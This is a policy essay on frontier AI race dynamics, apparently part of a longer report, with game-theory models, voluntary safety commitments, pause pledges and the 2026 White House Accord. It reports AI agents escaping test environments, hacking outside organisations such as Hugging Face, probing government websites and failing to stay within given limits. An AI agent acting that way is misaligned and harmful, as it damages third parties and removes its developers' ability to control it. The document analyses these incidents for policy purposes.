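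The institute's poll of American adults is better evidence of what the public thinks. In the institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, Hardin (2026) cites it to show that superintelligence "sorely lacks" public buy-in. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* reports that 64% agreed with the Statement and 5% supported the status quo. A commenter under plex's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) quotes slightly different wording, in which 64% thought developers shouldn't build superhuman AI until someone had proved it safe, and 5% supported "fast, unregulated development". Few people would choose an option described that way, and a campaigning organisation commissioned the poll, so the 5% figure probably understates support for carrying on roughly as now.

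Even a perfect poll wouldn't amount to consent. Answering a question doesn't commit anyone to anything, and the respondents didn't know which system they would face, how dangerous it was or what they would get in return. A majority can't consent for everyone else either. If 90% of the public welcomed superintelligence, a developer would still be imposing it on the other 10%. Nozick argues that a group has only the rights its members held separately, and that nobody has a right to do something merely because 51% of other people agree.

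By the same reasoning, 64% support doesn't by itself give anyone the right to impose a ban. But the poll is relevant to Nozick's argument about fear, since he would allow people to forbid acts that cause widespread fear no payment could remove. A court or legislature could use the poll as evidence that many people are probably afraid, but not as evidence that their fear is justified.

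## The case that only the state can bind a developer who refuses

The libertarian argument for force is that a dangerous developer is an aggressor. A more common argument for regulation, which doesn't depend on anyone being an aggressor, is that developers who would all prefer to be careful may race anyway, because each bears the full disadvantage of its own restraint while everyone shares the benefit. One holdout can undo the others' restraint, but a state can bind that holdout without its agreement.

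### Why two careful companies might race

Suppose two developers must each decide whether to test a new model for months before building on it or go fast. The table shows what each earns, in billions of dollars.

| | B is careful | B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 6 each | A earns 1, B earns 8 |
| **A goes fast** | A earns 8, B earns 1 | 3 each |

If both companies are careful, they share the market and have few accidents. If only one goes fast, it takes most of the customers. If both go fast, neither gets ahead, and accidents cost them both money.

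A's managers don't know what B will do, but going fast earns A 2 more either way. If B is careful, A earns 8 by going fast and 6 by being careful. If B goes fast, A earns 3 by going fast and 1 by being careful. B's managers reason the same way, so both companies go fast and earn 3 each, when they could have earned 6 each by being careful. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

This can happen even if neither company is reckless and both agree about the danger. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes that developers stop work together when tests reveal a dangerous ability. It cites a survey of 51 experts, 93% of whom thought a laboratory should pause if it found sufficiently dangerous capabilities. But a company that agrees still loses 5 in the example if it pauses and its rival doesn't.

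### When the companies can police each other

Real developers face this choice again with every new model, so they can punish each other. Suppose each company stays careful until the other goes fast, and then goes fast forever. A company that cheats earns 8 instead of 6 in the current round, but 3 instead of 6 in every later round.

Whether cheating pays depends on how much the company cares about the future. Let w be the weight it gives to the next round compared with this one. The later losses are worth 3w + 3w² + 3w³ and so on, which adds up to 3w/(1 − w). Staying careful is at least as good as cheating if

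3w/(1 − w) ≥ 2, which means w ≥ 0.4.

A company that values a dollar in the next round at 90 cents today easily passes this test. Two developers could therefore restrain each other for years without a court or regulator, which is the best theoretical case for voluntary restraint.

However, w also depends on whether there will be another round that matters. If the same company thinks there is a 60% chance that this round will decide the race, w falls to 0.9 × 0.4, or 0.36, and cheating becomes the better choice. The companies also need to catch cheating quickly. If detection takes one extra round, the cheater gets 8 twice, and w has to be at least 0.63 to deter cheating.

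A bigger prize also makes restraint harder. If going fast alone earned 20 instead of 8, w would have to be at least 0.82 for cooperation to hold. So cooperation is most likely to fail when a developer thinks it is close to a decisive lead, which is also when a mistake could do the most damage.

### What a penalty changes

Now suppose the state imposes a fine of 2.5 on any company that goes fast. Against a careful rival, going fast earns 5.5 and being careful earns 6. Against a fast rival, going fast earns 0.5 and being careful earns 1. Any fine above 2 makes being careful the better choice whatever the other company does. If both companies comply, neither pays the fine, and both earn 6 instead of 3. The fine has to be larger if the state often misses violations. If it catches only half of them, for example, the fine must be more than 4.

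A reward of more than 2 for being careful would work just as well as an incentive from the state, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, says that competition for staff and customers can provide such a reward. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He says those companies almost always became more interested in the practice, an effect he calls a "race to the top".

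This effect is probably real, but it depends on recruits knowing what a company does, and much of the relevant work happens in private. The reward for care also has to grow with the payoff from going fast alone. If that payoff were 20, the reward would have to exceed 14. A fine would have to grow too, but a company can't pay more than it owns, so a state might need the power to stop a project as well as to fine its owner.

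The state also has to be able to enforce its rules on both companies. If A is American and B is Chinese, an American fine makes A careful but leaves B free to go fast, so A earns 1 and B earns 8. President Trump has used the risk of China catching up as an argument for lighter rules, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Amodei proposes blocking sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, so that American companies have a large enough lead to be somewhat cautious. That might work for a few years, but it doesn't remove the dilemma between the two countries.

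### When both companies would rather race

In the first game, the companies themselves suffer when both go fast. We can change one number, so that they earn 7 each when both go fast, and suppose that the accidents harm the public instead.

| | Both careful | One fast, one careful | Both fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| First game | 6 each | 8 and 1 | 3 each |
| Changed game | 6 each | 8 and 1 | 7 each, plus harm to the public |

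Going fast is still the better choice for each company, but the companies no longer regret the result, because together they earn 14 by racing and 12 by being careful. If racing does 10 worth of harm to the public, the combined total for the companies and the public is 4 instead of 12. Racing is worse overall whenever the harm exceeds 2, even though the companies still prefer it.

A pact between the companies can't solve this problem, because neither company wants one. An assurance contract would fail because neither would sign it, even though neither would be holding out for a special advantage. Repeated play doesn't help either, because the punishment would be the other company going fast forever, which each company would welcome.

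In principle, the public could pay each company a little more than 1 to sign a binding agreement to be careful. But millions of people would have to take part in this bargain, whereas Coase's example had a single farmer, and companies would learn that they can profit by threatening the public.

A penalty can still work, but it has to be larger. A company facing a fast rival earns 7 by racing and 1 by being careful, so only a penalty above 6 makes care the better choice whatever the other company does. A smaller penalty can also help, by giving companies a reason to make a pact they would otherwise have refused. With a fine of 3, racing earns 5 against a careful rival and 4 against a fast one. Both companies then prefer to be careful together, and neither gains by cheating if it expects the other to keep its word.

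Frontier AI developers probably have stronger reasons to want common safety rules for some harms than for others. A developer whose model escapes its control may lose customers and face investigations, so it has some reason to want rules that prevent this. If its model helps criminals attack hospitals or lets employers replace millions of workers, other people bear most of the harm. We should therefore expect developers to ask for rules more readily when they would be harmed themselves, and their silence about a harm is poor evidence that it needs no rules.

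### What published models of the race assume

The numbers in these games are invented, and the games are mainly useful for showing which assumptions matter. Researchers have built more detailed models, but these rest on assumptions too.

*Racing to the Precipice*, published in 2013 by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, is the best-known model of an AI race. In it, several teams compete once to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses how much safety work to do, and more safety work slows it down. The winner's AI is either safe or a disaster for everyone, with odds that depend on the winner's safety work. "Enmity" measures how much a team minds a rival winning safely. At 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1, it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

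Suppose two teams know exactly how far apart they are, and the leader is ahead by a fifth of the time that full safety would take. If enmity is 1, the leader can reach only 20% of full safety, because if it were any more careful, the other team would overtake it by taking a bigger risk. The chance of disaster is then 80%. If enmity is 0.5, the leader can reach 40%, and the chance of disaster is 60%. If enmity is 0.2 or lower, the leader can be completely safe.

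Armstrong and his co-authors found that adding teams can make the race more dangerous, which is a problem for people who want many competitors in order to spread power. Teams in their model also took bigger risks when they knew more about one another's abilities. This suggests that inspections could still be useful, but that inspectors should report on a company's precautions without revealing its progress to rivals. The model includes no government and the teams race only once, so it can't show whether a law would work better than an agreement.

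The Anh Han and colleagues examined regulation directly in *To Regulate or Not* (2020). In their model, developers are either safe or unsafe, and they tend to copy whichever strategy earns more. Unsafe developers move faster but may suffer a disaster and lose everything. When the race is short and the prize is large, the result depends on the size of that risk. Suppose carelessness makes a developer 1.5 times as fast:

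| Chance that carelessness ends in disaster | What developers tend to do | What would earn developers more on average |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Go fast | Going fast |
| 33% to 78% | Go fast | Being careful |
| Above 78% | Are careful | Being careful |

The lower limit is the point where being 1.5 times as fast exactly offsets losing everything a third of the time. Han and his co-authors conclude that the dilemma exists only in the middle range, and that penalising all risk-taking could do harm by slowing useful innovation. This is a serious point against blanket regulation. But the basic model measures welfare by the developers' own earnings. If disasters also hurt bystanders, as in the changed game, taking care becomes better for society at a risk well below 33%, while the developers behave as before.

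In a later paper, Han and colleagues found that voluntary commitments could produce safe behaviour in a short race if other companies or an institution punished any company that broke its commitment. This supports private agreements with real sanctions, but it is less helpful against a developer that never signs, because the sanctions fall on developers that signed and then cheated.

A more pessimistic view comes from Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, a working paper that applies the same analysis to AI and to working hours. It lists five conditions under which sensible choices produce a bad result for everyone:

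- There are several independent players.
- Each player's choice can harm the others.
- Refusing to cooperate always pays more.
- Everyone would be better off if they all cooperated.
- Enforcing an agreement is difficult.

Dasdan argues that AI meets all five, and that repeated play won't sustain cooperation because that requires patient players, a game with no known end, and actions that everyone can see. The paper's main evidence is the drone war between Russia and Ukraine, in which both sides went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years. But no court has authority over two countries at war the way one does over two companies in California, so the drone war is better evidence about a race between America and China than about one between OpenAI and Anthropic. And if only an authority above the players can stop a race, national laws can't stop the one between countries.

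### Who is asking for binding rules

Some of the best-known supporters of regulation don't run frontier companies. Yoshua Bengio, who shared computing's Turing Award for his work on neural networks, and Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, both testified to the US Senate in July 2023. Russell wanted a regulator that could force companies to withdraw systems that broke the rules, for example by copying themselves or breaking into other computers. In 2024 both men co-wrote *Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress*, which asked governments to be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable systems and to halt it if worrying abilities appeared. Both also signed the Statement on Superintelligence, which Russell described as a demand for adequate safety measures more than a ban in the usual sense.

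People inside the companies have described the race similarly. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A week later, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao (Fortune, 2026). The letter said that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", as quoted in Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*.

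The signatories of the letter ask the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research, which is less than some of the letter's supporters want. As The Decoder points out, the letter doesn't call for a pause, and its signatories disagree about much else. It is strong evidence that many developers feel unable to slow down alone, but it doesn't commit them to any particular law.

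Amodei went further that September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like OpenAI's could take over computers across the internet. He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have.
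2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step alone. In the game, evaluators make cheating easier to detect, so cooperation can last even if developers put less weight on the future. Amodei said parts of the second step would need government support because they were legally difficult. Antitrust law is one source of that difficulty. A writer in Lawfare argues that a coordinated pause may be the most valuable safety measure available to the industry and also the one most likely to raise antitrust concerns.

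By the end of November, Amodei was asking for legislation. His proposals include compulsory testing, a power to block the training or use of dangerous models, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a powerful new model to help build the next one. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait, InfoCom reports. The difference fits the theory well, since a long delay disadvantages a company much less if its rivals must wait too, although a company might also start with a short trial for practical reasons. Amodei welcomed the White House accord but said that if even one company abandoned its voluntary commitments, that would be enough to endanger the public.

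OpenAI had asked for binding rules on 9 September. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote that AI-accelerated development "demands more than voluntary commitments", according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. The company wanted testing standards, independent assessments, cybersecurity requirements and compulsory incident reporting. It also wanted mandatory evaluations before a model's release, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. OpenAI said compatible international standards would also be necessary.

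Lawmakers aren't relying on legislation alone either. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) five days before OpenAI's announcement, the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws urged the companies to coordinate on pace, which they thought was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei likewise wants companies to agree on standards while Congress deliberates, because laws take time. Even if only the state can bind a holdout, voluntary restraint may still be necessary until the state acts.

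Others think Amodei's proposals are too weak. Representative Greg Casar replied to the November essay by again calling for a ban on AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports most of the proposals but doubts that mandatory risk reports will achieve much if an unwilling company can satisfy the law with empty paperwork.

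### Whether incumbents want to shut out rivals

Critics close to the White House see these requests as regulatory capture. They say OpenAI and Anthropic want rules that protect their dominance and raise smaller competitors' costs, according to NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models*. The political scientist Dave Karpf notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei proposed slowing it down. Karpf supports regulation and doesn't think the industry should be left to police itself.

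We can't tell from the game whether the companies are sincere. A developer that fears accidents would ask for a law binding everyone and keep racing until it got one, and so would a developer that wanted a cartel. Both companies earn more when they are careful, but the extra money in the table could come from fewer accidents or from customers who have to wait longer and pay more.

OpenAI says the rules it proposes should apply only to the handful of companies building the most powerful models and shouldn't restrict open models, so a start-up with a weaker model would have nothing to comply with. Anthropic says it has never advocated a ban on open-weight models. But Willison records that it didn't sign a July public letter supporting them, and that Amodei called for a crackdown on large-scale distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of someone else's. Such a crackdown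 could improve security, but it would also make it harder for cheaper rivals to catch up.

Anthropic's draft of a federal bill, which leaked in September, would have overridden some state AI laws. Mowshowitz argued in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that the federal standard it offered in return was too weak. Amodei's November proposal was less favourable to the companies, since it would let states exceed the federal standard in most areas and wouldn't protect developers who met that standard from being sued. A company seeking only to protect its profits would be unlikely to propose those terms.

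A limit on speed can also slow the leader more than its rivals. Suppose one company is six months ahead, and the law makes it wait 90 days before using its new model for research. A rival whose model is still below the legal threshold doesn't have to wait, so it could close about half the gap. If the threshold covers both companies, the leader keeps its six-month lead. If the law exempts models already in use when it passed, the leader could keep using its own while the rival waits for approval, and the critics would have a much stronger case.

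## Do voluntary promises hold when they become costly?

Frontier developers now say they want binding rules, but since 2023 they have also made many voluntary promises. Most were easy to keep. A developer that promises to describe what its new model can do would probably have done so anyway, because customers want to know. But if it promises to delay the model for three months, keeping that promise could lose it those customers. If a developer keeps such a promise while a rival is close behind, we learn much more about whether voluntary restraint works.

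### What companies did after signing at the White House

In July 2023, the Biden administration persuaded seven AI companies to sign eight commitments, including safety testing, protection against model theft, public reporting and research on risks to society. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined in 2024.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. Two researchers separately answered them for each company using what it had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on about three quarters of the answers and settled the rest with their colleagues. Companies got credit on an average of 53% of the questions, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

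The companies did much better on some promises than on others:

| What the company promised | Companies with public evidence of doing it, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what its models can do | 16 |
| Report which uses are inappropriate | 15 |
| Test its models for every risk the commitment names | 2 |
| Share safety information with the government | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |

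Reporting a model's abilities also advertises it, so unsurprisingly, every company did it. Protecting models from theft is expensive, and companies averaged 17% on that commitment. (The paper gives 22.9% in one place, but only 17% fits the company scores it describes.) However, the researchers could credit only what was public, and a company with excellent security may not want to publish the details.

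Some of the scores are too high. Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated pictures and sound, but half of them didn't make models that produce either. Meta got credit for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse.

The study also can't show that the promises changed anything, because a company that already tested its models in 2022 would get the same credit as one that started after signing. None of the 30 questions is about whether a company ever delayed or withheld a model, because the commitments didn't require companies to do so.

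After Donald Trump won the 2024 election, a reporter asked all 16 companies whether they would keep their promises to the outgoing administration. FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here* reports that only some said they would, and that Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. Silence doesn't prove that any company stopped complying, but saying yes would have been easy.

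### What companies wrote down after Seoul

Twenty companies, most of them at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, signed a promise that could cost much more to keep. Each agreed to publish a safety framework defining which risks it would consider intolerable. If it couldn't keep a model's risk below the intolerable level, it promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" (quoted in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, 2025).

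Publishing a framework is easier than abandoning a model, but eight of the 20 companies still hadn't published one by late 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the other 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria included whether a company had defined how much risk it would accept and whether outsiders would audit its work. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

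These industries have had decades to develop their methods, so the low scores are unsurprising. But a company that copied the best of the 12 companies' provisions on each point would have scored 54%, so most companies could have promised much more without inventing anything. The grades cover only what the companies wrote, so a company with careful engineers and a vague document would score badly. The graders also had a small conflict of interest, since their organisation, SaferAI, had helped the Emirati company G42 write the framework that came third.

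The frameworks are also vague about stopping. Under most of them, the company "may consider" a pause or will act "as appropriate", and its executives typically make the final decision. The companies had made a firm promise in Seoul, but most made stopping optional when they wrote their own rules.

Some companies later weakened their safety frameworks. In February 2025, xAI published a draft framework with specific limits on dangerous abilities and a commitment to let outsiders test its safeguards. In July it released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's limits on hacking ability. The final framework, published in August, had no such limits and said only that xAI "may" give outside testers some information. The third version of Google DeepMind's safety framework allowed the company to justify releasing a model partly on the grounds that it added little risk compared with competitors' models.

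A rule like Google DeepMind's can let risk rise without any company breaking a promise. Suppose each company will accept up to 5% more risk than that of the most dangerous model already on the market. After ten releases at that limit, the accepted risk is 1.05¹⁰, or about 1.63, times what it was at the start.

A company may have good reasons to revise a framework, and its staff may be just as careful afterwards. Stelling and colleagues say that outsiders can't tell whether this is the case, because companies often don't explain their changes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment of research on advanced AI, adds that nobody conducts standardised external audits of compliance with the frameworks.

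### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It listed the safeguards a model would need at each level of ability, and Anthropic promised to pause development if it couldn't put them in place in time. Many people considered this the firmest promise any developer had made.

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, let the company loosen its own restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, in 2024, had a much broader exception, which let Anthropic lower its safeguards if any competitor was about to reach the same level of ability without equivalent protection.

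On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped the pledge altogether. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company in the race game reasons the same way when it would earn 1 by being careful while its rival earns 8.

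Anthropic also wrote that this situation "has not yet arisen". The company withdrew its pledge without having broken it, before it ever had to pause.

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards against the use of its models for chemical and biological weapons. But it no longer promises on its own to maintain the security needed to stop a hostile government from stealing a model, and now only recommends that security for the whole industry. In place of that pledge, it publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and a list of safety goals that it calls public but not binding. It also promises to do more if it can be confident that other developers are doing the same. This is much like an assurance contract, but no other developer has signed on. By July, Anthropic had revised the policy four more times.

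In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund say they disliked the policy change at first but came to see it more favourably. They hadn't expected Anthropic to pause anyway, and they would rather a company be honest than keep a written promise it would ignore. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had become dangerous, since the admission could trigger a pause. But they worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises, and they note that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

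Honesty is a benefit, and the risk reports may help outsiders notice a danger. But the change is bad news for anyone who hoped a single company would hold back while its rivals didn't. Anthropic had done more than any other developer to promote a pause pledge, and after less than two and a half years it decided it couldn't make one alone. The new policy says third parties should probably decide which developers have to prove their systems safe, possibly through national regulation.

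### OpenAI and the attorneys general

OpenAI's best-known promise was about who would control the company and who would profit from it. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. When it needed more money in 2019, it created a for-profit subsidiary under the non-profit's control and capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they invested. Anything above that would go to the non-profit.

These terms became expensive as OpenAI grew. In December 2024, it proposed that the non-profit give up control of the business in return for shares. A few months later, SoftBank led a $40 billion funding round, with the right to invest much less if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of 2025.

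But OpenAI couldn't make this change on its own. It was incorporated in Delaware and has its headquarters in California, and the attorneys general of both states, who supervise charities, could have gone to court to stop it. In May 2025, after talks with both offices, OpenAI announced that the non-profit would stay in control.

OpenAI completed a revised restructuring plan in October 2025. The non-profit received about 26% of the company and the power to appoint and remove its directors. The plan removed the limits on investors' profits. Kathleen Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, agreed not to object if certain conditions were met. For example, a safety committee of the non-profit can stop a release, and on safety questions the company's directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' returns.

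So OpenAI at least partly kept the promise that two states could enforce, and gave up the one that would have cost investors the most if OpenAI became enormously profitable. The states' attorneys general probably made a large difference, since OpenAI had already announced a different plan. But they had this power only because OpenAI started as a charity, and they wouldn't have it over a developer that began as an ordinary company.

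When OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023, it promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. Nobody outside the company could enforce that promise. In May 2024, Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that the team never received the promised computing power.

### The pauses of 2026

Developers did accept some costly restraint in 2026, mostly after their own AI agents had entered other organisations' systems.

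| Who was affected | What the developer did next |
|---|---|
| Hugging Face and parts of OpenAI's own systems, in July | OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and held its largest planned training run until 28 August |
| Outside organisations in four incidents that Anthropic disclosed between July and September | Anthropic stopped outside hacking tests of its models, and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks |
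| US government websites that OpenAI's agents probed over the summer, and an outside chatbot that an agent contacted on 20 September | OpenAI stopped the training run involved in the September incident, then paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models |

OpenAI described its August pause in *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident it had better safeguards. Later that month, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within the limits it was given in internal tests. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that Meta has also disclosed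 an incident in which a model reached beyond its test environment.

These decisions are the best evidence in favour of voluntary restraint. No law required OpenAI to stop its training, and its decision to shelve the model is particularly impressive because it acted on its own tests before any customer had used the model. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that OpenAI has also put off selling shares to the public until it can "make confident safety decisions".

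But the companies could afford these costs. A two-week pause is about 4% of a year, and OpenAI kept selling its existing models. The day after the news about GPT-6.1 Astra, it announced a range of new products, including a personal assistant. It was also reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, so it could do without a public share sale for a while.

Most of the restraint also came late. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) reports that a United Nations scientific panel found that agents at OpenAI had been misbehaving since May. According to Basu, The New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the attacks. The July case therefore suggests that a developer will react to an incident, but it doesn't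 show that a developer will act on warnings beforehand.

The written promises seem to have mattered little. Anthropic gave up its pause pledge in February but still paused some of its training in the summer. Both companies stopped work after losing control of their own agents. Those failures were embarrassing and could have led to lawsuits, so the companies had reasons to act regardless of what they had promised. No developer in these cases paused because its product would put people out of work or give the company too much power.

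### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. They committed their companies to four layers of controls and audits:

| Layer | What the company agreed to do | What the accord leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor its models during training and use for dangers such as hacking and biological weapons | What level of danger should stop a release |
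| Internal team | Check that the controls work and fix any problems | How quickly to fix them |
| Outside auditor or evaluator | Let it assess the controls independently | Who qualifies, what they test and whether anyone publishes the results |
| Independent board committee | Receive reports from the other three layers and make sure the company fixes problems | What the directors must do about a serious danger |

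The accord has no penalties and assigns no federal agency to check compliance, as an analysis published by Mondaq explains, although Trump called it "morally binding". The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards.

The accord doesn't define what makes an auditor independent. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two developers could both meet the commitment with audits of very different quality. For example, one could pay a firm to read its paperwork for two weeks, while the other gives a team of hackers six months to attack its systems. Desai runs a company that sells such audits, so she would benefit from stricter rules, but she is right.

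On 3 December, members of Trump's AI task force met the signatories and set dates. CNA (2026) reports that each company agreed to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for its internal controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim to" have their board committees review compliance by then.

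These dates make the accord easier to check than the 2023 commitments, which had no system for monitoring compliance. But meeting the dates would show little about whether a company will make sacrifices, because hiring an auditor costs very little compared with delaying a model. A harder test will come if an auditor finds a serious fault in a model just before its release, because the accord does not require the company to wait.

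Some outside scrutiny began before these dates. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) lists among its sources an independent assessment by METR, published by November, of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The assessment came within two months of Amodei's September promise to give evaluators access, but one assessment doesn't show that they will keep it.

### What happened in the chemical industry

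The chemical industry tried something similar decades earlier. In December 1984, gas escaped from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The public lost trust in chemical companies generally, and their American trade association responded with Responsible Care, a programme that required members to adopt codes on pollution, accidents and dealing with local communities. The association had no formal penalty for members that ignored the codes.

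Andrew King and Michael Lenox studied the results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), using government records of toxic releases from more than 3,000 chemical plants between 1987 and 1996. They compared each plant's pollution with the amount they estimated was normal for its size and type, giving more weight to more poisonous chemicals.

Dirtier companies were more likely to join. Members reduced their pollution no faster than companies outside the programme, and possibly more slowly, so joining didn't seem to help. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit penalties, since a careless company can benefit from the programme's good reputation while the others do the work.

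The later *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger, 2013) was even less favourable, estimating that members' plants produced about 16% more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than they would have outside the programme.

But in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), the same two economists estimated that Responsible Care prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, cutting accidents by more than two thirds. Companies chose whether to join, and both studies had to correct for this statistically, so the exact figures are uncertain.

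The difference makes sense if companies restrain themselves mainly to avoid harm to themselves. An explosion destroys the company's own plant and may kill its workers, but people living nearby bear most of the harm from pollution. The 2026 pauses fit this pattern, since most followed escapes that also hurt the developers.

There are far fewer frontier AI developers than chemical companies, and journalists and researchers watch them closely, so a careless developer can't hide among the others as easily. But King and Lenox could check the chemical industry's claims only because a 1986 law forced plants to report their toxic releases. Most of what researchers know about AI developers' conduct comes from what the companies choose to publish.

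### How much restraint comes from the threat of law

Responsible Care began when chemical companies had good reason to fear stricter laws. The threat of a law, known as the shadow of regulation, can make firms restrain themselves before the law exists.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that Congress will pass a law that would cost it $5 billion. A pause would cost $200 million, but it would reassure politicians and cut the chance to 20%. The expected saving is 10% of $5 billion, or $500 million, which is more than the pause costs. If Congress then loses interest and the chance falls to 3%, a pause that cuts it to 2% has an expected saving of just $50 million. The developer would now lose $150 million by pausing, even if its models were as dangerous as before.

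There is some evidence that companies behave this way. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett compared toxic releases across American states and found that companies cut their releases more where conservation groups had more members and stricter laws were presumably more likely.

AI developers faced many legal and political threats in 2026. A member of Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, three days after OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face. The Federal Trade Commission was investigating the leading laboratories, and several states had passed AI safety laws. Crowell & Moring also mention private lawsuits, investigations by state attorneys general and the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill that resembles the accord. OpenAI's first pause, announced in August, could easily have been a response to some of these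 threats.

On the other hand, Trump had rejected new restrictions on AI shortly before OpenAI paused its training in September, so companies had little reason to fear new rules from the White House. They also had to consider the states, Congress, the courts and Europe, though, so the threat of regulation could still have influenced the pause.

Trump revoked Biden's main AI safety order soon after taking office in 2025, and one expert had predicted to FedScoop that safety would become a lower priority. Over the next 13 months, xAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all weakened their frameworks. That fits the theory, but several companies published their first frameworks in February 2025, just after the threat of federal regulation had receded. Competition was also intensifying, which could explain why the three companies weakened theirs.

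Some of the promises are no longer purely voluntary. A California law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time they violate that framework. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every ten minutes, so the fine is a weak deterrent. The threat of fines may also encourage companies to write vaguer frameworks, since a promise to do what the company considers appropriate is hard to break.

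At least three motives could explain the restraint of 2026, and they lead to different predictions:

| Main reason for restraint | What we should see |
|---|---|
| Threat of law | Pauses become shorter or rarer when bills fail, even if the models are just as dangerous |
| The company's own losses | Developers respond to escaped agents whatever politicians do, but show little restraint over harm to outsiders |
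| Managers' convictions | Developers hold back before an incident, even in private, and even when only outsiders would suffer |

The summer pauses fit either of the first two explanations. Anthropic's decision to limit the release of Mythos looks more like conviction, since outsiders would have suffered most from the model's hacking abilities, although caution may also have helped the company's reputation. OpenAI's handling of GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to classify. The company acted before the release, but few customers would want an agent that exceeds its instructions.

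OpenAI announced its September pause within hours of disclosing that its agents had probed government sites, so the public timing can't show whether fear of a political reaction was the main reason for the pause. Internal records would help answer that. If OpenAI's managers decided to pause before they knew the public would hear about an incident, fear of a political reaction was probably not their main reason. The Federal Trade Commission or a Senate committee might be able to obtain the managers' emails.

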